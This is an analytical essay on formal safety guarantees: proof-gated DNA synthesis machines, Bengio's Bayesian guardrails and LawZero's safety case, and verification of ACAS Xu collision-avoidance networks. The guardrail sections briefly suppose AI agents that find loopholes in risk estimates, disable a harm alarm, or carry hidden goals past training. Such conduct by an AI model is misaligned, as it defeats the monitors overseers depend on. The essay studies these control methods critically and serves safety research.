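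Testing has weaknesses beyond the limits Dalrymple described. Testers need access to the models, and the American government had for a time blocked access for all testing bodies outside the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the institute had resumed testing by 12 October. That day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans to build up British skills in AI verification, which is still a new field, strengthen cyber defences and improve the handling of incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

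## The proposal for DNA synthesis machines with proofs of safety

DNA synthesis machines build DNA from a sequence the customer supplies. Researchers depend on them for work on vaccines and cancer treatments, but somebody could also use one to make a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, proposed that such machines should not run without a proof of safety. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, both later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

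The DNA synthesis example became one of the most disputed in the debate about formal guarantees for AI, largely because people disagreed about what the proof would show. By early 2025 they had given three answers: that the DNA is harmless to people, that a safety board has approved it, and that it encodes nothing that would let a virus into human cells.

### Proof-carrying code and hardware

The paper's subtitle is "The Only Path to Controllable AGI", where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Tegmark and Omohundro expect any such system to be as good at breaking into computers as the best human hackers, so they want safeguards that work whatever the AI is trying to do.

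The proposal relies mainly on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A program comes with a formal proof that it will satisfy a stated specification when run. The computer checks the proof before running the program, much as ARIA's gatekeeper would, so nobody has to trust the program's author.

Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to machines. Their "provably compliant hardware" acts only after a secure chip confirms that a formal rule permits the action. The machine erases its secret keys if its sensors detect tampering. The rule may require a mathematical proof or only a digital signature. A machine would therefore count as provably compliant whether it checked a proof about a piece of DNA or a signature from a committee, although these are very different kinds of evidence.

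Most of this hardware did not exist in 2023. The paper's open problems include developing a framework for it and proving that sensors would detect every physically possible attack.

The two also expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally be ordinary code that people can verify, not neural networks. A network would learn a task, and other tools would turn what it had learned into code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small success. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automatic tool extracted a Python program from it. They then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those that weren't in the training data. That proof could refer to an exact definition of addition, but there is no exact definition of "safe for humans".

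### The argument that there is no other way

Tegmark and Omohundro base their "only path" claim on Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that, because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail. They argue that a powerful AI may find that way, and that a malicious one will use it.

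This is correct for a fully specified computer, and it doesn't require Gödel. Checking every state one by one would either find a failure or prove that there isn't one, though in practice there may be far too many states to check.

The argument does not apply to biology. If the axioms people have written down for biology don't settle whether a sequence is harmful, then by Gödel's theorem the sequence causes harm in some model of those axioms, but that model may not be the real world. The lack of a safety proof shows only that the axioms are too weak to rule out harm. If some of the axioms are false, even a valid proof doesn't rule out harm.

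Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that the alternatives are weak. For example, people can get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and the weights of one of Meta's models leaked within a week. These are good reasons to want stronger protection, but they don't show that every other kind of control must fail. Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that proof is the only path that *guarantees* safety, which is nearly true by definition because they count only proof as a guarantee.

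### The wording of the proposal

The DNA example comes from a scenario in which terrorists use AGI to design a virus and hire a laboratory to make it. Tegmark and Omohundro write that provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage. Two of the stages involve biology:

- "biochemical design AI would not synthesize designs unless they were provably safe for humans"
- "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety"

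The design AI thus needs a proof about the effect on people. The synthesis machine needs "a proof of safety", but the paper doesn't specify which property that means or mention a list of approved sequences.

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues added two more descriptions. They mention machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" as an easy early goal that needs no complex specification. The same paper later describes a "bioengineering agent" that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. Its world model would cover the relationship between molecular structure and disease. This agent would require a large part of biology to be expressed in formal terms, while the first goal requires only a list of known pathogens.

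### A proof that the DNA is harmless

The two critiques that Ammann considered the most substantive both assumed the demanding version. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof needs rules and data, and that biology can provide neither. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered only 20 minutes of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a disease can take years to show its effects. Researchers at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate a whole brain would need a million times as much.

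In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that the proposal asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He adds that biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. His summary of the paper is slightly wrong, because he describes the synthesis machine as proving that the DNA is "safe for humans". The paper does ask for that proof, but from the design AI, one stage earlier.

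Dickson overstates what a proof would need when he says that only a complete simulation of the body could predict a new virus's effects precisely. As with Ammann's temperature model, a limit is enough. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. Let m be its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. Without friction, the energy E never changes:

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

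Since ½mv² can't be negative, ½kx² can't exceed E, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). This proof needs no simulation, but it depends on the law of conservation of energy. Nobody in the discussion offered a comparable law from which it would follow that a piece of DNA is harmless.

Another participant, who strongly supports proof-carrying code, explained the difficulty better than Dickson had. Programmers can prove that their own program does what they intend, but it is much harder to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's software, because the proof has to cover that software too. Proving that DNA is harmless is like the harder problem, except that the proof would have to cover the human body, and nobody has its source code.

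The critics are right about this version. The closest available thing to a proof of safety is a statistical bound. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) presents a screening system with a "certified" limit on the average share of hazardous orders that it misses. When new hazards may differ from those used to calibrate the system, that limit is between 24% and 49%. The system may do much better than that, but the certificate would still be valid if it missed almost a quarter of all hazards.

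Hasan attributes the limitation to a shortage of calibration data. With n known hazards, the method can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), so certifying a rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 examples. A public database has enough, but adding more known hazards doesn't by itself remove the allowance for new hazards that differ from them.

### A check against an approved list

Omohundro replied to Dickson that a governing body could sign the sequences it considers safe, and that the machine would make only sequences with a valid signature. He later told Hatfield-Dodds that he and Tegmark had assumed a list of allowed sequences, drawn up by, say, a biosafety board, and had certainly not proposed an automatic system for deciding which DNA is safe for humans. The proof would show that no AI could get the machine to make anything not on the list.

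Call the approved list L. The proof establishes, for every sequence s:

if the machine makes s, then s is on L

What people want to know is whether s is harmless if the machine makes it. To get there they need one more step:

if s is on L, then s is harmless

The board vouches for that step using ordinary expert judgement. Suppose the list has 10,000 entries, and each has an independent chance of one in 100,000 of being a hazard that the board missed. The chance that the list contains at least one hazard is then about 9.5%. The machine would make that sequence for anyone who asked, and the proof would still hold. The proof also doesn't cover what people do with approved DNA.

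In practice, screening systems usually look for known hazards instead. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes one called SecureDNA. It compares an order with a database of hazards and returns a signed, time-stamped record showing that the check took place and which version of the database it used. Scientists vouch for the database itself, and laboratories with permission to work on hazardous DNA can get exemptions.

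Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on more than 67 million base pairs of DNA from real orders. Over 99% of the sequences passed, and the system raised no random false alarms, so screening need not hinder ordinary research. The trial is much weaker evidence of how many hazards the system would miss, because few of these orders contained any.

A list of hazards lets through anything not yet listed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, observes that screening has often relied on similarity to known hazards, and that AI-assisted design is straining it. Omohundro's version has the advantage of using an approved list, which is stricter because the machine refuses to make anything that isn't on it.

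The disadvantage of the list is that research depends on new sequences. DNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 letters. Baum and colleagues noticed that a single customer may order many variants of one gene. Each variant would have to wait for the board's approval. A board with a long queue would be tempted to approve whole families of sequences at once, or to let software decide. Both shortcuts require a general theory of which DNA is harmless, and Omohundro proposed the list to avoid needing one.

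Omohundro's critics paid too little attention to the hardware lock on the machine. Baum and colleagues say that software can't force a machine without such a lock to take part in screening. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes much the same remedy as Omohundro, a security module in each desktop synthesizer that requires a signed token from a certified source.

The lock also depends on assumptions. A signature is only hard to forge if certain mathematical functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Omohundro acknowledged in 2024 that cryptographers add this as an axiom, and that systems proved secure on that basis may not be secure if it is false. He also gave a hardware example, an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same memory cells so often that neighbouring bits flip, even though this is impossible in the digital model of the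 chip. Omohundro sees this as a reason to extend proofs down to the physics of the chip. But the physical model would need testing as well, and Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. Tamper sensors help once the machine has left the factory, but somebody still has to vouch that the factory built it correctly.

Omohundro's account of what he and Tegmark meant is only partly convincing. In its favour, the 2023 paper says that proofs are worth having before anyone can specify "Don't harm humans", because proving properties that are easier to specify already brings large benefits. An approved list fits that well. It doesn't fit the design AI whose products must be "provably safe for humans", or the bioengineering agent in the paper he co-wrote in 2024. He had narrowed and improved the proposal, but the broader version that the critics addressed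 came from papers he co-wrote.

### A test for entry into human cells

Ammann thinks a proof about biology is possible if it covers less, so she did not fall back on a list. She offers such a proof as an example of the sound overapproximation she relies on elsewhere. She starts from the premise that a virus can't infect people unless it gets into their cells. The test pairs each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells and models whether the two together could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus can't infect a human.

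This test avoids simulating Dickson's 36 trillion cells. If a virus encodes 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of surface protein, there are 30,000 pairs to examine, each in a tiny patch of membrane. That is a lot of work, but far less than simulating a body for years. The test also errs on the side of caution, since it would reject some helpful gene therapies that have to enter cells to work.

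The proof would be about models of proteins, so biologists would have to vouch for the models, the list of surface proteins and the assumption that looking at pairs is enough. Nobody can yet vouch for all of this, and Ammann herself says the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities.

Even a perfect cell-entry test would miss many dangers. A toxin can hurt people without any virus entering a cell, and a virus that can't infect humans may still infect livestock or crops. Dalrymple, Ammann and colleagues had included toxic substances in their specification for the bioengineering agent, so the test covers only part of what they had set out to prevent.

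Ammann's longer plan changes the property again. Because the test would also catch useful drugs, she suggests developing an antibody against each protein that fails it, and refusing only the proteins for which no antibody is possible. Laboratories would store the antibody designs, clinics would produce the antibodies when needed, and a monitoring network would watch for outbreaks. The machine could then make DNA that lets a virus into cells, as long as a design for an antibody against it was stored. Safety would depend on the antibody working in patients and reaching them in time, which no proof about the machine or the proteins can establish. She presents the plan as an illustration and doesn't claim it is the only solution.

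### The same label for each

| What "provably safe" means | What the proof would establish | Who vouches for the rest | Harms that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DNA is harmless to people | No harm to people in a model of human biology | Biologists, for a model that nobody has | Harms that the model or the definition of harm leaves out |
| The DNA is on an approved list | The machine makes only listed sequences | The safety board, the holders of the signing keys and the manufacturer | Mistakes in the list, misuse of approved DNA, machines without the lock |
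| The DNA does not let a virus into human cells | No modelled pair of proteins allows entry | Biologists, for the protein models and the list of surface proteins | Toxins, diseases of animals and crops |

The approved list is the only one of these that engineers could come close to proving with known methods, and that proof would involve no biology. A proof of harmlessness would be the most useful, but it is the furthest from being achieved.

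In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark uses "provable" in its strongest sense. He says he means making the harm impossible under the laws of physics, not persuading a judge, and one of the harms he mentions is a designer pandemic. An approved list can't do that, because no law of physics stops a board from making a mistake. The 2023 paper also uses the weaker sense, persuading someone, when it compares its scheme to drug regulation, where a company must "prove" to government experts that a drug meets safety standards. Companies do this with clinical trials, which give statistical evidence that must then persuade the experts.

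Readers of the technical discussion could work out which property each person meant, though even Hatfield-Dodds mixed up two of them. Someone buying a machine has less information. Suppose a university buys one with a list of approved sequences and a valid proof, and its managers hear only that it is provably safe. If they think this means the machine can't make anything harmful, they may stop reviewing what their laboratories make and who has access to it. Those reviews protect against mistakes in the list and misuse of approved sequences, which the proof does not cover.

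## Bayesian bounds on the probability of harm

The proposals so far depend on a world model that somebody has to vouch for, and nobody can vouch for a model of human biology. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has worked on cases where nobody knows which model is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that weights many theories of the world by the evidence and blocks an action if its chance of harm is too high under any plausible theory.

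They compare the theories to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the available data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule that member. If it adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, its estimate can't be lower than the correct one. This only works if the person who is right is on the committee.

### The two theorems

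A theory τ gives a probability to everything the system might observe. Each theory starts with a prior weight P(τ). After the system has seen data D, Bayes' rule gives the theory a posterior weight:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ)

Here P(D | τ) is the probability of the data if τ is true, and ∝ means that the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Let h(τ) be the probability, under τ, that a proposed action causes harm in the current situation, and let τ* be the true theory. The guardrail needs an upper limit on h(τ*) even though τ* is unknown.

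The simpler theorem is for independent data, where every observation is a separate draw from the same unchanging source, like repeated rolls of one die. It assumes that the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that no two of them give the same probabilities to the data, and that τ* is among them with a prior weight above zero. With probability 1, the weight of τ* then approaches 1, and after some number N of observations τ* outweighs every other theory for good. Let τ̃ be the theory with the largest product P(τ | D) · h(τ), so that it is both plausible and pessimistic. From N observations on,

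h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃)

The theorem holds because τ̃ has no more weight than τ*, but its product of weight and h is at least as large. So h(τ̃) must be at least as large as h(τ*), and the guardrail blocks the action if h(τ̃) exceeds a chosen limit. But the theorem doesn't give a value for N, so people using the guardrail can't tell whether they have enough data for the bound to hold.

An AI's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. Another theorem allows for this, and for theories that make identical predictions. Rank the theories by posterior weight, and keep a theory if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Call the set of kept theories K, and let δ be the chance of failure that people will accept. If α < δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

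h(τ*) ≤ the largest h(τ) among the theories in K

This works because evidence rarely counts strongly against the true theory. Bengio and colleagues compare 1/P(τ* | D) to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, buyers could expect a profit. The true theory's weight therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior value. Unless that happens, the true theory stays in K as long as α is smaller than that twentieth, and the largest estimate in K is at least as high as the true theory's.

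If the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and the bound must hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. In practice nobody knows P(τ*), because nobody knows which theory is true. People can choose a very small α as a precaution, but no α works if the true theory has zero prior weight.

### When the true theory is missing

Suppose a chemical plant has always run its reactor at 80 degrees or below, and an AI proposes a run at 95. The guardrail uses two theories with equal weight and blocks any action whose chance of causing a leak could exceed 1%. For the hotter run, the chance of a leak is 0.1% under theory A and 0.2% under theory B. The true chance is 10%, because a seal softens above 90 degrees and neither theory includes the seal. At 80 degrees or below, the true chance is 0.01% per run, the same as under both theories.

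The largest estimate is 0.2%, so the guardrail allows the run. The real risk is fifty times the stated bound.

More data from ordinary runs don't help. Each observation multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by

P(observation | A) / P(observation | B) = 1

After a million runs, the two theories still have half the weight each, and the bound remains 0.2%. Lowering α doesn't change the bound, because both theories are already in K. Checking past predictions against results wouldn't reveal a problem either, since both theories fit those results as well as the truth does.

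Data from the hotter runs wouldn't correct the guardrail. If the plant makes 100 runs at 95 degrees and ten of them leak, B's weight rises from 50% to about 99.9%, because B makes leaks more likely than A does. The bound stays at 0.2%, because the guardrail is limited to the theories it has. A run-time monitor would be valuable here, since comparing the ten leaks with the 0.2 that B predicts for 100 runs would show that something was wrong.

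Bengio and colleagues say that their bounds depend on the true theory having some prior weight, and they give an example of what can happen otherwise. A coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior weight are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same margin. Suppose these theories put the probability of heads at 60% and 40%. After 10,000 tosses, an excess of 100 heads over tails is ordinary, yet it makes the odds in favour of the heads theory about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. If tails later lead by 100, the odds favour the tails theory just as strongly. The system keeps switching forever between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

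Bengio and colleagues also note that, with independent data, the weight generally concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can match the data best and still be badly wrong about an untried action. They hope that later work with partial theories, such as people's cautious stories about what might go wrong, could remove the need for one complete and correct model.

### Estimating the weights and defining harm

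Nobody can compute exact posterior weights for a large set of theories. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate them, and list the effect of its errors as an open problem. One worry is that the agent proposing actions may have learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

The theorems treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't. Developers don't have to write a rule defining it, but they need a source of data about when it occurs, and the paper leaves finding that source to future work. Suppose the plant's data come from a leak alarm. A theory about leaks and a theory about recorded leaks predict the same records as long as the alarm works, so the data can't distinguish them. A small enough α keeps both in K. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to disable the alarm, but only if the theory about leaks also counts disabling it as harm.

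### Many theories or one best guess

The best defence of the guardrail is that the alternatives do worse. Suppose the plant's guardrail had a third theory that includes the seal, weighted at 1%, with A and B at 49.5% each. The table compares three ways to estimate the chance of a leak at 95 degrees.

| Rule | Seal theory missing | Seal theory has 1% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Use the most probable theory | 0.1% or 0.2% (a tie) | 0.1% or 0.2% (a tie) |
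| Average the theories by weight | 0.15% | 0.25% |
| Use the most pessimistic theory in K | 0.2% | 10% |

With a 1% limit, only the cautious rule blocks the run, and it does so only if the set includes the seal theory. Without that theory, the cautious rule does no worse than the others.

Bengio and colleagues compared such rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. The payouts depend on a hidden setting with 1,024 possible values, each treated as a theory. With α close to 1, K contained little more than the most probable theory, so the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging. The experiment therefore supports using many theories rather than one best guess, but it does not show a clear advantage for the cautious rule over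 averaging. It also did not test what happens when the true theory is missing, because the true setting was always among the 1,024.

The caution that stops dangerous runs can also stop safe ones. A theory with 1% of the weight can be enough to stop a run even if the theory is mistaken, and some mistaken theories fit any amount of data. Bengio and colleagues give no limit on how overcautious the system could be, but they suggest that a human mentor could show it which behaviour is harmless.

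The defence succeeds as a comparison between methods, but it doesn't make 0.2% a true upper limit on the risk at the plant. A manager who would have double-checked that figure as a best guess might not do so when it is presented as a proven bound.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) build a larger proposal, Scientist AI, on the same idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system would explain the world and answer questions about it, without goals of its own. It would have a world model that generates theories and a neural network that uses them to estimate probabilities. It could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents.

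The paper repeats the argument for considering many theories and adds that ordinary training lets a network assign all probability to one of several explanations that fit the data equally well.

To avoid leaving out the truth, Bengio and colleagues put no limit on the length of a theory. A theory's prior weight falls exponentially with its length in bits. If each extra bit halves the weight, a 100-bit theory starts with a weight of roughly 10⁻³⁰. The truth is then very probably in the set, but the theorem for dependent data would require an α even smaller than that, which would cause the problem seen in the slot machine example.

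The system also has to find the true theory. Bengio and colleagues compare this search to a visually impaired person looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, who can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. For a working guardrail, a theory that the search never finds might as well be missing. They suggest starting the system with every existing scientific theory. This could well save the chemical plant, since materials scientists know that seals soften, but it would help less with a hazard that nobody has described.

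The paper's summary calls Scientist AI "trustworthy and safe by design" and claims "hard safety guarantees asymptotically" as computing power grows. More computing power brings the network closer to the exact posterior. But at the plant, the exact posterior does not account for the seal, and averaging its theories gives 0.15%. The summary adds that only more or better data can reveal some aspects of the world, and a later section acknowledges that researchers had tried the methods only on fairly short theories in particular fields.

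### LawZero's safety case

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. Its backers have given it $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026 LawZero published a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

Unlike the 2024 paper, the safety case addresses the concern that training might accidentally produce a predictor with hidden goals. LawZero's remedy is to never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor also learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it explains human writing instead of imitating it.

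The main theorem concerns "dangerous" predictors. Using such a predictor, even behind its guardrail, raises the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. At every stage of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly. A search for dangerous predictors could disprove a claim that R is small but couldn't prove it.

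They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, harm occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If one shared flaw caused all the errors, the chance of all 10,000 would equal the chance of the flaw, which might be nearer to 1%.

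The definition of "dangerous" is narrow because it uses the posterior's odds of harm. At the chemical plant, the test would use the posterior's 0.15%, not the true 10%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and call the posterior's ability to recognise the relevant hazards a question "not settled by our theorems". They also require that a correct model be among those considered, and that whatever causes future events has already been at work in the past. In support of the first requirement, they point out that their models can be computer programs of any length, which can express every known scientific theory.

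The 2026 guardrail is also less cautious than the 2024 version in one respect. It averages over theories, with conservative limits, instead of using the most pessimistic plausible theory. If a theory with 1% of the weight predicts harm, that prediction now counts only in proportion to that weight.

The paper says that any neural network with finite training may be overconfident on some questions, though such questions become rarer in ordinary use as training continues. It does not cover attackers who look for them. It also leaves designers to decide what counts as harm. The authors say that defining harm well enough to withstand a system that searches for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

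### What the public heard

Bengio's public statements have included some conditions from the start. At the launch he said a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He also said the system would have "a sense of humility" because it gives probabilities instead of definite answers. Those probabilities reflect uncertainty about which of the system's theories is right, but not about whether the right theory is among them.

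In January 2026, the headline of Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) credited Yoshua Bengio with a solution to AI's greatest risks. His claims in the interview were more modest. He said he was very convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals, and warned that even a safe method could be misused.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the safety case, describes the case as "resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The release says the argument excludes misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agentic systems. But it also quotes a LawZero director who calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier AI, and it says the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small without defining "dangerous". The exclusion of one-off honest mistakes comes closest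 to covering the problem at the chemical plant, but the guardrail there would make the same mistake every time the AI proposed a hot run.

A day later, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) said in the summary under its headline that the safety case backs an AI built to "watch, judge, and block" the models readers already run. The summary mentioned no conditions, so readers could easily think the proof covers a finished product.

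The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail tool for existing commercial models. The safety case, however, is about a predictor that LawZero would train from scratch on specially prepared data. It gives requirements for preparing the data but no finished method. The 2025 paper's short-term plan was to build on existing language models. If the first product does that, customers who buy it because of the safety case will be relying on a proof about a different system.

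## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Most of the proofs proposed in the last three sections don't exist yet, but researchers completed proofs some years ago for neural networks that tell an unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. These proofs covered only the networks' advice at a single moment. When other researchers examined whole encounters, they found that following the advice could end in a near mid-air collision.

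The networks come from a research prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a new collision-avoidance system called ACAS X. Its designers worked out in advance which way an aircraft should turn in a very large number of situations and stored the answers in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the table's size as more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to give similar advice using less than 3 megabytes in total.

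The system has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. The last two determine which of 45 networks the system uses, one for each combination of five possible pieces of advice and nine time settings. The chosen network uses the other five inputs to score each piece of advice: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

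### Proofs about one decision

Each network has 300 hidden nodes. A node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. This simple rule makes proofs possible. Take a tiny network with one input x and two nodes:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

To prove that y never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs, we only need to check four cases, because each of the two nodes is either "on", meaning that it passes on a positive number, or off. If neither is on, y = 0. If only the first is on, y = x, and x is at most 1. If both are on, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The second node can't be on alone, because any x above 1 also turns on the first.

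With 300 nodes, each either on or off, there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, avoids going through them all. It searches for an input that breaks the property, using a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It lets a node's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistency. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a node only after repairing that node several times. Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle all the others. If the search rules out every case, no input breaks the property.

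One of the ten properties says that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Let H be the set of such situations, within fixed limits on distance and speed, and let s be the score for each piece of advice. Then the property is:

for every x in H, s(clear) > min{s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}

Reluplex took just under eight hours to prove one property for all 42 networks on which the researchers tested it. Proving another property for 41 networks took four and a half days, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more.

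A failed proof could also show that the specification needed correcting. One property requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex found exceptions in 35 networks. The researchers decided these were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.

### From one decision to an encounter

The property about an intruder ahead requires the system to advise a turn, but not one that avoids the intruder. Suppose the system alternates every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn. Every piece of advice satisfies the property, but the aircraft's heading only swings between 0 and 3 degrees from its original course, and after 10,000 feet it has moved about 260 feet sideways. If the intruder flies straight down the original course at the same height, the two aircraft come within 500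 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

To rule out such cases, a proof has to include the motion of the aircraft. Let zₜ be the positions, headings and speeds after t seconds, let N be the networks and F the laws of motion:

aₜ = N(zₜ, aₜ₋₁) and zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ)

People want to know that no starting position leads to a state zₜ in which the aircraft are too close, but Reluplex's properties concern only the network N. Engineers call checking N alone open-loop verification. They call analyzing N together with the aircraft dynamics F closed-loop verification.

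Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out the closed-loop analysis for the full range of speeds. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line.

They worked backwards from near collisions. They first divided all the ways in which two aircraft can be too close into 1,267,200 groups, according to position, speed, heading, previous advice and whether the aircraft were changing height relative to each other. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. They then ran the networks on those earlier situations and discarded any in which the networks would have given different advice. They repeated this process to go further back, one second at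 a time. If a chain of situations reaches a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, which is outside the system's range, it describes a complete encounter that ends in a near collision. If every chain ends before reaching that point, there is no such encounter.

To make the number of situations finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before giving them to the networks. The analysis therefore applied to a rounded version of the system. When the analysis found a near collision, they replayed the encounter with the original networks to check whether the near collision still happened.

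Finding near collisions took less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft from beyond the system's range. The system advises a turn as soon as it can, but the two aircraft still nearly collide. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or an explicit instruction not to turn.

In another, more worrying case, an intruder is catching up from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The system then turns the aircraft back into that path, causing a near collision that would not have happened without the system.

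A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advice switches from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder's direction passes the point where the angle jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The situation has hardly changed, but one of the network's inputs has moved from one end of its scale to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

They also looked for speeds at which they could prove the system safe.

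| Speed of the aircraft (feet per second) | Speed of the intruder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 185 | Rounded version proved safe |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Rounded version proved safe |
| 950 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,200 | Near collision with the original networks |
| 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Near collisions with the original networks |

The proof in the second row checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. It applies only if the aircraft flies at about 1,100 kilometres an hour or more, faster than an airliner cruises. The first row uses the speeds from an earlier closed-loop proof that other researchers produced for a simpler system. Someone told that the networks had passed at those speeds, but not what the speeds were, would completely misunderstand the system.

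The favourable assumptions make the near collisions stronger evidence of a fault, but they also weaken the proofs. Real intruders sometimes fly straight, so a system that fails against a straight-flying intruder has a real fault. But real intruders also turn, and the proofs don't cover that. The proofs also cover the distance only at one-second intervals. Two aircraft approaching at a combined 2,400 feet per second can enter and leave the 500-foot circle in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover the time between checks.

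### The table, the prototype and aircraft in service

Bak and Tran analysed the networks from the early prototype, not the original table or any system in service, so their results don't show that an aircraft with ACAS Xu has these faults. The table may share some of them, since the networks learned from it, while others may have come from compressing it. The suspected problem with the jump in the angle concerns how the networks receive their inputs, and a table might not have it.

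The results also do not show that the networks are worse than no system. Bak and Tran note that no collision avoidance system can be completely safe if the intruder is faster and steers towards the aircraft. Engineers therefore usually simulate many encounters and compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. By that measure, a system can be well worth having even if it causes some near collisions, such as the one with the intruder from behind.

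The ACAS Xu properties are a clear example of a specification gap. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove that a network gives certain kinds of advice in certain situations, but what people want is for the aircraft not to collide. They did not claim to have proved that the aircraft would not collide. They presented the networks as a test case for a new tool, and many of the properties they checked concern unnecessary or inconsistent warnings.

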